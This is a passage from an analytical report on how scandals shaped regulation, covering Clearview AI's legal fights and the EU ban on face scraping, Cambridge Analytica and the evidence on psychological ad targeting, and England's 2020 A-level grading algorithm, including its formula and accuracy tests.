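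Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, lists three questions: whether Clearview monitors people in the UK, whether its work relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. The charity Privacy International, which supports the regulator, argues that a yes to the first question ends the appeal, because Clearview claims no state exemption for its own activities. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview says its tool does not monitor behaviour and that a deletion order could put it out of business.

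The court has not yet ruled. Even if the regulator wins, the First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine should stand (RPC, *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection*, 2026). More than four years after the fine, no British court has considered either question.

### The European ban

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, fifteen months after Hill's article. The draft's list of banned practices did not include scraping faces. In October 2021 the European Parliament passed a resolution on AI in criminal justice that named Clearview, said it had collected its pictures illegally, and called for a ban on police use of private facial recognition databases. The version of the Act that Parliament adopted in June 2023 added a ban on scraping faces, and the member states accepted it in negotiations that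 December.

The final Act bans AI systems that build or enlarge facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 breaches have carried fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The Act does not mention Clearview, but the 2021 resolution is good evidence that lawmakers had it in mind, and the wording closely matches its business. They were also thinking of more than Clearview, since the clause covers CCTV, which Clearview was not accused of copying, and would apply to other face-search services such as PimEyes, which anyone can use. European data protection authorities had taken a similar view in 2022, advising that police could not justify relying on a database built by indiscriminate scraping.

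The scandal probably explains the AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping of facial images, but not the Act itself, which the Commission's leadership had promised before Hill's article appeared. The ban also seems to have depended on the Act, because Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States had the same scandal and none of them had passed a similar national ban by the time Europe's took effect. In 2021, US senators citing Clearview introduced the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data that a seller had gathered by breaking a website's terms. The House passed a version in April 2024, but the Senate did not.

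The EU ban may have little effect on Clearview. It applies to companies that sell their systems in the EU or whose results are used there, and Clearview says it has no customers in Europe. Data protection law applies based on whose face is in the picture, so it covers a French person wherever the search takes place. European regulators had already ruled Clearview's practice illegal under that law. The ban is more useful against a European start-up that wants to copy Clearview, because regulators could order it to stop without arguing over consent or legitimate interests.

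### Who still buys it

Clearview's database held over 60 billion images by 2026, according to Ashfords. Pipitone found in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* that police at Nashville's airport have used the service since May 2020, four months after the exposure. The US Bureau of Indian Affairs uses it to look for missing people, according to agency records that Kimery (2026) cites in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement is also a customer, according to Cushing and Masnick of the blog Techdirt. Ukraine's defence ministry began using the service in 2022, after the Russian invasion.

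Clearview AI advertises the good its searches do. In October 2026 it announced that an operation on Long Island, run with a child protection group, had located 34 missing children and teenagers (Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026)). Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* that the company is also working on a prototype that would extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates.

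### Old laws and one new clause

The case mostly supports the view that a scandal leads regulators to enforce existing law more than it produces new law. Every regulator that ruled against Clearview relied on a statute older than the scandal, and Australia's dates from 1988. No regulator seems to have used any of these laws against the company before January 2020, when hundreds of police agencies were already running searches. Regulators learned from Hill's article that there was something to investigate.

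European regulators could act against Clearview, an American company with no European office, because the GDPR covers the monitoring of people in Europe from abroad. The GDPR took effect only in May 2018, and the 1995 directive it replaced applied to a foreign company only if it used equipment in Europe. The Commission had proposed the change in 2012, long before Clearview existed.

The effect of the old laws depended on what Clearview had to lose in each place. In Illinois it faced ruinous damages that courts could enforce, and it changed its business across the United States. In Australia it faced an order with no fine attached. Canada's federal commissioner could only make recommendations, because the country's main privacy law gives that office no power to issue orders, as Samra of the law firm Gowling WLG explains. When Canadian commissioners published their findings, they said in a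 joint statement with OIPC BC, British Columbia's privacy regulator, that the case showed the need for stronger law. In 2022 the government introduced a bill that would have let the federal commissioner issue orders, but it died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

Clearview's own lawsuits have also changed the law, and in Alberta they narrowed it. In May 2025 a judge there upheld the province's order against the company, as Torys' *L'affaire Clearview en Alberta* (2025) reports. The judge also found parts of Alberta's privacy law unconstitutional where they stop organisations from collecting public information on the internet without consent. *Alberta's private sector privacy law found unconstitutional*, a note by the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, calls the ruling a possible milestone for companies that want to scrape data.

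## What did Cambridge Analytica change, and did its methods work?

The Cambridge Analytica scandal cost Facebook $5 billion, helped a privacy law pass California's legislature and probably shaped the European Union's limits on targeted political advertising. The EU had adopted the GDPR two years before the scandal, though people often mention the two together. No regulator showed that the firm's methods had changed a vote, and some of its own staff worried about its managers' public statements.

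### How a quiz collected data on 87 million people

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, was running a Facebook app called thisisyourdigitallife. Its users took a personality quiz and let the app read their Facebook data, including the pages and posts they had liked. Facebook also let the app read the data of users' friends, unless those friends had restricted this in their privacy settings. Kogan found some quiz takers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them a dollar each, according to Mother Jones' *Don’t Blame Ted Cruz for Facebook’s Sins* (2015). Some of them complained at the time that he was breaking the marketplace's rules.

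In the letter that closed its investigation, the ICO (2020) put the number of app users at about 300,000 and repeated Facebook's estimate that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people, or roughly 290 per user. That estimate is plausible because the average Facebook user had around 340 friends in 2014, according to Gawker's *Ted Cruz Bought Personal Data on Tens of Millions of Americans*, and many users had friends in common.

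Kogan had both quiz scores and Likes for the people who took the quiz, so he could work out which Likes went with which scores. He could then use those patterns to predict scores for their friends, who had not taken the quiz. If quiz takers who liked a certain science-fiction series tended to score as introverts, the model would label a friend who liked it as a probable introvert.

In June 2014 Kogan's company, Global Science Research, signed a contract to sell the data to SCL Elections, the British company behind the Cambridge Analytica brand. The app reached 87 million people, but the ICO found that Kogan's company sent SCL data on about 2.1 million American voters in four batches that autumn, and eventually on roughly 30 million. SCL matched these people by name, date of birth and location to the voter and consumer records it already held.

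Facebook had cut off most of the access apps had to friends' data almost three years before the scandal broke. Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, had complained about that access to the Irish data protection regulator in 2011. Facebook announced the change in April 2014 and gave existing apps about a year to adjust. Kogan asked to keep his access for longer, for research. Facebook refused but left his app running for the rest of the year, and he went on collecting data.

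### The same story in 2015 and 2018

The *Guardian* reported much of this on 11 December 2015. According to Privacy International's summary (*Cambridge Analytica data analysis drives Ted Cruz presidential campaign*), Senator Ted Cruz, who was seeking the Republican nomination for president, had paid at least $750,000 that year to use tens of millions of Facebook profiles that Cambridge Analytica had gathered without their owners' permission. Other outlets covered the story the same day (e.g. Leswing, 2015, *Ted Cruz’s Secret Weapon*). The reaction was mild. A *Mother Jones* writer called psychological profiling of Facebook users "practically old hat", no regulator fined anyone over it, and no parliament held hearings.

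Facebook learned of the harvesting in late 2015, but it did not tell the people affected and took only limited steps to recover the data, The Observer later reported. Alexander Nix, who ran SCL Elections, certified in April 2017 that the company had destroyed all the data. The ICO found that SCL's staff had used searches and scripts to delete it but were confused about how well the deletion had worked.

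On 16 March 2018 Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica, just before new reports that the firm had improperly obtained more than 50 million profiles, according to The Texas Tribune (2018). The reports appeared in the *Observer* and the *New York Times*. Their named source, former insider Christopher Wylie, told the *Observer* that the firm had exploited Facebook data to target people's "inner demons". Channel 4 News then broadcast undercover film of Nix boasting about dirty tricks. Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg testified to the US Congress for two days in April and to the European Parliament in May. In November legislators from nine countries questioned a Facebook executive in London beside an empty chair with Zuckerberg's name on it.

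The two rounds of reporting described the same app, academic and buyer, and nearly the same number of profiles. The facts about data collection were already public in 2015, so they cannot explain why the two rounds had different effects.

Several other things had changed by 2018. Reporters now had a whistleblower with documents, and evidence that Facebook had kept quiet for two years. The firm had also moved from Cruz, who lost, to Donald Trump, who won, so a story that in 2015 was about an odd purchase by one candidate in a crowded primary might now have been about how a president got elected. Institutions were also ready to respond. The ICO had been investigating the use of data in politics since May 2017, according to BusinessCloud's *ICO chief* (2018), and congressional committees were already examining Russian activity on Facebook.

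All of these changed together, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. The election result seems the most likely, because it gave politicians a direct interest in the answer. After that, the story spread partly because it was already spreading, which is called an availability cascade. In *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO's investigation* (2020), the Information Commissioner recalled that the use of people's data became "a dinner table topic", with a television drama and a Netflix documentary.

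### What the scandal caused

| Change | When work on it began | Outcome | Likely effect of the scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Proposed in 2012 | Applied from May 2018 | None on the text |
| ICO fine on Facebook | Investigation opened in May 2017 | £500,000, paid November 2019 | Focused the investigation on Facebook |
| US penalty on Facebook | Investigation confirmed in March 2018 | $5 billion, July 2019 | Direct cause |
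| California's privacy act | Ballot initiative filed in September 2017 | Signed June 2018 | Weakened the opposition |
| EU rules on political advertising | Proposed in November 2021 | Applied from October 2025 | Probably influenced the content |

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave companies two years to prepare. It looked like a response to Cambridge Analytica because it became enforceable ten weeks after the story broke. Fortune (2018) noted that many websites and advertising networks were still unprepared.

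The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the law at the time, according to the law firm Wiggin. Facebook's 2017 revenue was about $40.7 billion, so a 4% fine under the newer law could have reached $1.6 billion. Facebook appealed, then settled and paid in full. The ICO also prosecuted SCL Elections for ignoring an enforcement notice, which cost the company £18,000. Nix was barred from running a company for seven years. Investigators audited 14 other organisations, including the main British political parties and credit reference agencies, because the investigation had begun, before Wylie became known, with a concern about "invisible processing" of voters' data.

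In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced an existing order against Facebook. To settle charges that it had deceived users about privacy, Facebook had promised in 2012 not to misrepresent how much control they had over their information. In July 2019 the FTC found that Facebook had broken that promise, partly by letting apps take the data of users' friends. The $5 billion penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and far larger than any earlier privacy fine. A new order required a privacy committee on the company's board and made Zuckerberg personally certify compliance. The commissioners split three to two, and the dissenters objected that Facebook could keep its business model.

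The FTC's response is the clearest case of cause and effect in the affair. The agency announced its investigation nine days after the stories appeared, and its complaint dealt with the same conduct. The 2012 order was already in force when the *Guardian* published its first story, but the FTC took no public action before the later stories.

### California's law was already on paper

Six months before the scandal, the San Francisco property developer Alastair Mactaggart (2017) had drafted most of the privacy act's central ideas in *The Consumer Right to Privacy Act of 2018*. He wrote it for a petition, which in California puts a proposed law directly to the voters if it gets enough signatures. The proposal would have let Californians ask a business what personal information it held about them and tell it to stop selling that information. It would also have barred the business from charging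 them more or refusing them service for doing so.

Technology and telecoms companies opposed the initiative. In February 2018 Facebook gave $200,000 to a committee fighting it, according to KALW (2018), a San Francisco radio station. After the scandal broke, Mactaggart wrote to Zuckerberg demanding his support. According to the broadcaster KQED, the campaign said that same week that it already had enough signatures to reach the ballot, so it must have gathered nearly all of them before the scandal. On 11 April, the second day of Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress, Facebook stopped funding the opposition. A spokesman for the opposing committee told CalMatters (2018), a Californian news site, that Facebook still opposed the measure and had not asked for its $200,000 back.

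Mactaggart's side submitted 625,000 signatures for the initiative at the start of May, according to the Associated Press (2018). He had spent about $3 million, and technology companies were prepared to spend up to $100 million to defeat it, Fortune reported. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed something similar. The California Secretary of State (2018) had set 28 June as the last day for withdrawal. On that day, both chambers passed the California Consumer Privacy Act with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018), and the governor signed it. The Act was to take effect only if Mactaggart withdrew the initiative.

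Legislators wrote in the findings at the start of LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018) that Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of tens of millions of people, and that Californians' desire for privacy controls was "heightened" as a result. But the Act's core rights and the deadline came from the petition, and both existed without the scandal. The legislature added a right to have data deleted and a rule that businesses need permission to sell the data of children under 16.

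Before March 2018, the companies could reasonably hope that a $100 million campaign would persuade voters to reject the initiative. The scandal most likely mattered because it made that plan much riskier, so a bill that legislators could amend later became the safer choice. Facebook supported the bill while calling it "not perfect" (Meyer, 2018). Nicole Ozer of the ACLU of California said in a statement published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the bill "utterly fails" to provide the protections the public had demanded after the scandal.

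The Act also does not closely fit the offence. Facebook gave Kogan's app access to people's data but did not sell it to him. To protect themselves, the quiz takers' friends would have had to object in advance to an app they had never heard of. The affair also had a national audience, and members of Congress questioned Zuckerberg for two days, but seven years later Congress had still passed no general privacy law. Unlike California, it had no finished text and no deadline.

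### Europe's rules on political advertising

In October 2018 the European Parliament passed a resolution on Facebook and Cambridge Analytica that called for a ban on profiling people for electoral purposes. The European Commission proposed a regulation on political advertising three years later, and the EU adopted it in March 2024. Most of it has applied since 10 October 2025.

Political adverts in the EU must now carry a label stating who paid for them and whether the advertiser targeted them at particular people. Political advertisers may target people online only with data that those people provided and separately agreed to have used for political advertising. They may not target people through profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or ethnic origin. Fines can reach 6% of an organisation's worldwide turnover.

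These rules would have stopped a European version of Kogan's project, since the friends had neither provided their data themselves nor agreed to its use. The content check therefore supports a link, much as it does for the EU's ban on face scraping after Clearview AI. The timing is weaker evidence, because seven years passed and the Commission was also responding to foreign interference in elections. In response to the regulation, Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped carrying political adverts in the EU before the rules took effect, which the Parliament's resolution had not asked for. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements".

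### Can Likes reveal a personality?

The scientific evidence behind the firm's pitch was public well before the scandal. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Likes of more than 58,000 Facebook users to predict their political attitudes, ethnicity and sexuality, and were correct in more than 80% of cases. Predictions of personality were weaker. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a review of such research, gives correlations between 0.29 and 0.43 for the five standard personality traits, where 1 would be perfect.

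A correlation of 0.40 means that Likes account for 16% of the variation in people's test scores, since the share of variation two measures have in common is the square of their correlation. That is enough to identify a group that is more introverted than average, but not to tell reliably whether any one member is introverted.

Kosinski told the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where he taught, that he had been "warning about these risks for years". His research then became part of the debate over whether those risks were real.

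### The test with beauty adverts

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), published four months before the scandal, reported three experiments that reached about 3.7 million Facebook users. Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used a database of millions of people's Likes and personality scores to find the Likes most typical of each type. "Stargate" and "Computers" marked introverts, and "Making People Laugh" marked extraverts.

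The largest experiment advertised a British beauty retailer to women. Some adverts were styled for extraverts and others for introverts, and each style went to both groups. This matters because one set of adverts might simply be better. If every advert sells more to its intended audience than to the other, quality alone cannot explain the difference.

The campaign reached 3,129,993 people over seven days and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an advert that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one, with about 15 purchases for every 100,000 women reached, against 10. That is one extra sale for every 19,000 women reached with a matched advert. Matching made no difference to how many women clicked.

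A second experiment promoted a crossword app to people who scored high or low on openness, the taste for novelty over convention. Adverts matched to the audience's openness led to 1.31 times as many installations as mismatched ones, but the gain came almost entirely from people low in openness. The third promoted a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience. An advert that began "Phew! Hard day?" produced about 1.2 times the installation rate of the company's usual one, which began "Ready? FIRE!". This test had no mismatched audience, so it is weaker evidence that personality explains the gain.

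Dean Eckles and colleagues raised a more basic problem. Facebook's software selects who within an audience sees an advert, favouring people who are predicted to respond. If it happened to show the matched adverts to more women who had recently been shopping for make-up, the matched groups would buy more, whatever their personalities. Matz and colleagues agreed in *Reply to Eckles et al* that such software could spoil field studies in general, but thought it very unlikely to explain their results. Their defence is reasonable, because the bias would have had to favour the matched audience for both styles of advert.

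Later work has strengthened the general objection. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that the platforms' testing tools send different adverts to different mixes of users, and that the experimenter cannot detect how the mixes differ. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues raised a similar objection to marketing research in general in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (2025). The 1.54 figure may well be right, but nobody can rule out that part of it came from Facebook's choices about which users saw which advert.

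### What Cambridge Analytica could really do

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) seized or reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and tried to reconstruct how the firm had worked. The firm's analysts used common methods, mostly relying on free, widely available software libraries and trying different models until one gave the best predictions. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone new. Internal messages showed that the firm's staff were also sceptical of the models.

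The firm advertised over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this might be an exaggeration, and the files it found support that view. As of September 2015, the largest datasets held about 3,000 data points per person on 100 million people and about 500 per person on 160 million. Facebook Likes added 570 for 30 million people, and the psychological profiles added ten. A person in all the main datasets would have had a little over 4,100 data points. Nearly all of these were ordinary commercial and voter data that other campaigns could also buy.

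The firm used the data to score voters and group similar people for advertising. The ICO could not determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data, or which parts of it. The US Senate's intelligence committee could not settle the question either, because British authorities had already seized the firm's communications. Denham told a House of Commons committee that the senators had never asked the ICO for the evidence.

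The ICO also found that the firm had not taken part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early work on membership data from UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the EU. Kogan's data covered American voters, so nobody could have used it in the referendum. Some supporters of Brexit presented this as a complete acquittal. Byline Times (2020) objected that the ICO's letter was limited in scope and that informed critics had never claimed the firm took part in the referendum. But the introduction to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a 2024 paper, still lists the Vote Leave campaign among the firm's clients.

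### Newer evidence on tailored messages

Face cream sales are a poor test of whether adverts can change votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments in 2018 and found that campaign contact in American general elections had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. Tailored adverts would have to change votes where ordinary campaigning does not.

Researchers can avoid Facebook's software by recruiting people directly and choosing who sees which message. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), people read iPhone adverts that an AI system had written for different personalities. Those who were one standard deviation more extraverted than average said they would pay about $33 more after reading the version for extraverts. The randomisation is sound, but the results are survey answers rather than purchases.

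*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) compared political adverts that matched people's openness with adverts that did not. The matched adverts were still more persuasive when the researchers warned people about the targeting. The EU regulation's labels may therefore tell voters they have been targeted without protecting them, so its consent requirement probably protects them more.

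Tailoring messages to individuals added little persuasive effect in the largest recent experiment, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with AI chatbots. Giving the chatbot personal information about the person added less than one percentage point to its effect on their opinions. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, increased the effect much more. The most persuasive chatbots also made more false statements.

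A smaller study did find that tailoring made an AI more persuasive. Francesco Salvi and colleagues published an experiment in May 2025 in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, the odds of the opponent moving towards its side were 81% higher than in a debate with a human. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human. The two studies are not quite comparable, because Salvi's team used demographic facts and Hackenburg's tested several kinds of personal information. Hackenburg's larger study covered hundreds of issues and is probably the better guide to how much tailoring adds.

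The studies suggest that matching a message to a person's traits can make it a little more persuasive, and sometimes more than a little. Cambridge Analytica had weaker models than the researchers did, and steering voters is harder than selling crosswords. Its claim to have found a way to do so was very probably salesmanship.

### Rules that did not need the method to work

Regulators could act without deciding whether Cambridge Analytica's methods worked. Facebook broke British law by letting an app take people's data without proper consent and by failing to keep it safe, and it broke its 2012 promise to the FTC in much the same way. A woman whose data reached Kogan because her cousin took a quiz had lost control of it, whether or not the firm then judged her personality correctly.

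The ICO spent three years on the evidence and could not connect Kogan's data to a particular campaign. If the law had required proof that the data changed votes, Facebook would probably have paid nothing.

The EU's limits on targeting political adverts are harder to defend in this way, because part of their purpose is to prevent manipulation. If tailored messages hardly work, the rules prevent little manipulation and still have drawbacks. Since October 2025, parties in the EU have been unable to buy political adverts on Facebook or Google, which will hurt small parties more than large ones with money for television. The consent rule can still be justified as privacy protection, and the labels help voters see who is paying. But the limits on targeting were adopted after the scandal without experiments on whether targeted adverts persuade people, and legislators will need those experiments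 to judge whether the limits are worth keeping.

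## What did the 2020 A-level grading algorithm change?

Ofqual, England's exams regulator, published more than 300 pages about the model it used to set A-level grades in 2020, including tests of its accuracy. Four days later the government abandoned the results. The affair ended the use of algorithms to grade pupils in England, and it probably contributed to a requirement that government departments publicly describe their algorithms. It did not lead Parliament to restrict automated decisions, and a law passed in 2025 loosened the limits on them.

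### What ministers asked for

Pupils in England usually take A-levels at 18, most often in three subjects. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Parliament that schools would close to most pupils because of the coronavirus pandemic and that the summer exams would not take place. He said the government would make sure pupils did not suffer unfairly. On 31 March he sent Ofqual a formal direction that also said the national spread of grades should be similar to that of earlier years.

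Ministers wanted an A in 2020 to mean the same to a university or an employer as an A in 2019. Ofqual already had a legal duty to keep standards consistent over time. It told the public inquiry into the pandemic that it must also promote public confidence in qualifications, and acknowledged that the two duties can conflict when consistent standards lead to results the public dislikes. It said its role was then to explain the results.

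Ofqual did not let teachers decide the grades because it expected them to be generous. Its report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, published on results day, reviews studies in which teachers overestimated about a third of their pupils' grades and underestimated about a sixth. Teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades, so Ofqual asked schools to rank their pupils in each subject as well as give the grade each would most likely have achieved.

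The teachers' grades were as generous as Ofqual had feared. They would have put 37.7% of A-level entries at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. That is reasonable for any one pupil, but it inflates the overall results because some pupils have a bad day every year.

### How the model worked out a school's grades

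For most A-level entries, the exam boards used the teachers' rankings of students and ignored the grades teachers had proposed. They calculated how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, then gave them out in rank order from the top.

The calculation began with the school's results in that subject, normally over the previous three years. The boards then adjusted for whether this year's pupils were stronger or weaker than earlier pupils, based on their GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. They divided pupils nationally into ten bands by average GCSE score and worked out what share of each band later got each A-level grade. In Ofqual's illustration, 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, against 6.7% of the fifth band. The boards used these national rates to predict the share of A grades for the school's past pupils and for its current pupils. The difference between the two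 predictions measured how much the intake had changed.

Some pupils have no GCSE results on record, so the boards reduced the adjustment accordingly. The formula for each grade was:

P = (1 − r) × c + r × (c + q − p)

P is the share of pupils who should get that grade or better, and c is the share of the school's past pupils who did. The prediction for the current group is q, and the prediction for past groups is p. The weight r is the share of pupils with GCSE results in the past or current group, whichever is lower.

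In a hypothetical school, 20% of past pupils got an A or better (c). National rates predict 25% for the current group (q) and 22% for past groups (p), and 80% of pupils have GCSE results (r). The school's share of A or better grades is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × (20% + 25% − 22%) = 22.4%. The formula simplifies to c + r × (q − p), or 20% plus 0.8 of the three-point improvement in the intake.

If 25 pupils entered, 22.4% came to 5.6 pupils, which the boards rounded to six. The top six in the rank order got an A or better. The seventh got a B at best, even if her teachers were sure she would have got an A.

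A pupil's GCSE results affected the prediction for her group but not her own grade directly. In a class of 25, the top-ranked pupil could get an A* only if the formula gave the school at least 2% A* grades, so a brilliant pupil at a school that had never had an A* would probably miss out. The same rule gave the lowest-ranked pupil a U if 4% of past pupils had failed and the intake had not changed, even if the teachers had given everyone at least a C.

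Results at other schools could also change a pupil's grade. The boards gave everyone a notional mark, with 100 marks to each grade and A starting at 500, and then shifted the national grade boundaries so that overall results would match predictions. If the formula gives the invented school 5% A* grades, its sixth-ranked pupil has a notional mark of 502. She would drop to a B if the boards raised the boundary for an A to 505.

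### The exemption for small classes

Past results are a poor guide to how a class of four will do, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight where numbers were small. It measured size with the harmonic mean of the current entry and the total number of past pupils, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. The exam boards used only the teachers' grades below 5, only the model above 15, and a blend of the two in between. A subject with six pupils in 2020 and 18 over the previous three years had a harmonic mean of nine, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 60%.

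The exemption for small classes raised grades much more in some subjects than in others. Ofqual counted 70% of schools offering German as below the lower limit, but only 8% of those offering psychology. As a result, the share of German grades at A or above was 15.8 percentage points above the national prediction, while psychology's was half a point above. Ofqual considered lowering grades in larger classes to compensate but decided this would be unfair to their pupils.

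### How accurate was it?

Ofqual tested the model on pupils who sat exams in 2019. The model gave the same grade as the exam to 68% of pupils in history, 61% in maths, 42% in German and 27% in Italian. About 33,000 of the 84,000 maths candidates would have received a different grade from the one they earned. These figures leave out the small-class exemption, which Ofqual could not test because it had no comparable teachers' grades for 2019.

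Most of the errors were small. When Ofqual left out schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject, the model came within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects. Ofqual also noted that exam marking is inexact. It compared the model's accuracy with the chance that an ordinary examiner's marks lead to the same grade as a senior examiner's, and found the two ranges broadly similar.

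The test behind that comparison assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly. Teachers make ranking mistakes, so the model was almost certainly less accurate in 2020, but nobody can say by how much because nobody sat the exams.

The model was also slightly less accurate than another of the 11 approaches Ofqual compared. The other approach matched more grades in all eight subjects for which Ofqual published a comparison, but the difference was always less than two percentage points. Ofqual said it had also considered how evenly each approach treated different groups of pupils and how easily the exam boards could run it.

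### Whose grades fell

The exam boards issued 718,276 A-level grades, and 39.1% of them, about 281,000, were lower than the teachers' grades. About 25,000 were lower by two grades or more, and only 2.2% of all grades were higher. National results still improved on 2019, with 27.6% of grades at A or above, up 2.4 points. People were angry about the gap between the results and the teachers' grades, and few noticed that results had risen overall.

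The share of grades at A or above rose at every type of school, by very different amounts:

| Type of school or college | 2019 | 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy (state school run by a trust) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form or further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

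The share of top grades rose by more than twice as many percentage points at private schools as at comprehensives, and this became a symbol of the unfairness. The difference was probably mainly because private schools tend to have smaller classes, so more of their pupils kept their teachers' generous grades. In proportion to 2019, though, top grades rose by about a tenth at both types of school. Colleges, which often teach large classes, had the strongest complaint.

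Ofqual's own analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against particular groups of pupils. The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the grading models in all four UK nations in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) and accepted that gaps between groups had not widened. But it judged that a key cause of public dissatisfaction was the belief that poorer pupils had lost out.

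### The warnings

The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, wrote to Ofqual in April 2020 about the difficulties ahead and offered to help. Ofqual set up a technical advisory group, but the society thought too few of the group's members were independent of government and the exam regulators, and proposed two of its own Fellows. Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row* reports that Ofqual turned the offer down because the statisticians would not sign a non-disclosure agreement.

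The society and Ofqual disagreed about what the agreement meant. On 14 August the society's president and vice-president, Ashby and Witherspoon, told the statistics regulator that its terms had caused them "real concern". Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, replied that it covered only confidential information shared within the group and did not stop members from commenting on the model (Research Live, *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms*). In his letter, he accused the society of causing "widespread misunderstanding and suspicion" (Ofqual, 2020). A minister later told the House of Lords that a member of the society had sat on the group (Hansard, *Education*, 2020). So Ofqual had some statistical advice, but few outsiders could examine the model before it produced real grades.

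Parliament's Education Committee gave a more public warning in *Getting the grades they’ve earned* (2020), published on 11 July, a month before the results. The committee said the system might be biased against disadvantaged and ethnic minority pupils, and asked Ofqual to publish the model at once, according to Tes' *MPs warn of 2020 GCSE and A-level grading bias* (2020). It had also heard that relying on past results might be unfair to newer schools, the BBC's *GCSE and A-level results 'could be affected by bias'* reported. Schools Week's *Grading system risks ‘inaccuracy and bias’ against disadvantaged pupils, MPs warn* raised the case of schools that had recently improved and would get no credit for it.

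Ofqual published an outline of the method on 21 July and the full details only on results day. The statistics regulator listed Ofqual's reasons for waiting, including fears that early publication would make pupils anxious and affect the grades teachers submitted. On 12 August, the day before the results, the committee's chair repeated its concerns in the PoliticsHome article *The unconscious bias of standardised grades*. A peer told the House of Lords that the exam group Cambridge Assessment had also warned ministers and Ofqual of serious flaws two weeks before the results.

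The critics were clearly right that the formula disadvantaged improving schools, because it ignored better teaching since the earlier results. According to Ofqual's figures, they were less accurate in warning of bias against whole groups of pupils. Neither warning led ministers to change the method.

### From Scotland's reversal to England's

Scotland published its results on 4 August, nine days before England. The Scottish exam body had lowered about 125,000 of the grades teachers had given. In Highers, the exams that Scottish universities use for entry, it had cut the pass rate by about 15 percentage points among pupils from the poorest areas and by about 7 among those from the richest. On 11 August the Scottish education secretary, John Swinney, restored the teachers' grades.

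Williamson kept the English model and promised that pupils could use their mock exam results to appeal. The grades came out on 13 August. Students marched from Downing Street to the Department for Education, and newspapers and broadcasters found pupils whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew them within hours.

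On 17 August Williamson and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades, as did Wales and Northern Ireland. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils in England received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. As a result, at least 37.7% of grades were A or above, 1.5 times the 2019 share.

The controversy clearly caused the grading model's withdrawal. Ministers had defended the model until the results came out, and no new test of its accuracy appeared in the four days before they withdrew it. Scotland's example also contributed, because once Scottish pupils had their teachers' grades, English pupils competing with them for university places had an obvious grievance.

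The government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' grades, although the technical evidence did not favour the change. The algorithm had known error rates, while nobody had been able to test the teachers' grades. Ofqual had also warned that teachers at some schools graded more generously than those at others. Pupils with strict teachers now had to compete with pupils who had been graded more leniently.

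By the end of August, Ofqual's chief regulator had resigned and the prime minister had removed the education department's top civil servant. Williamson kept his job for another year. When the pandemic forced the government to cancel exams again in 2021, he promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". Grades rose further that year and returned to about their 2019 level only in 2023.

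### A review and a public register

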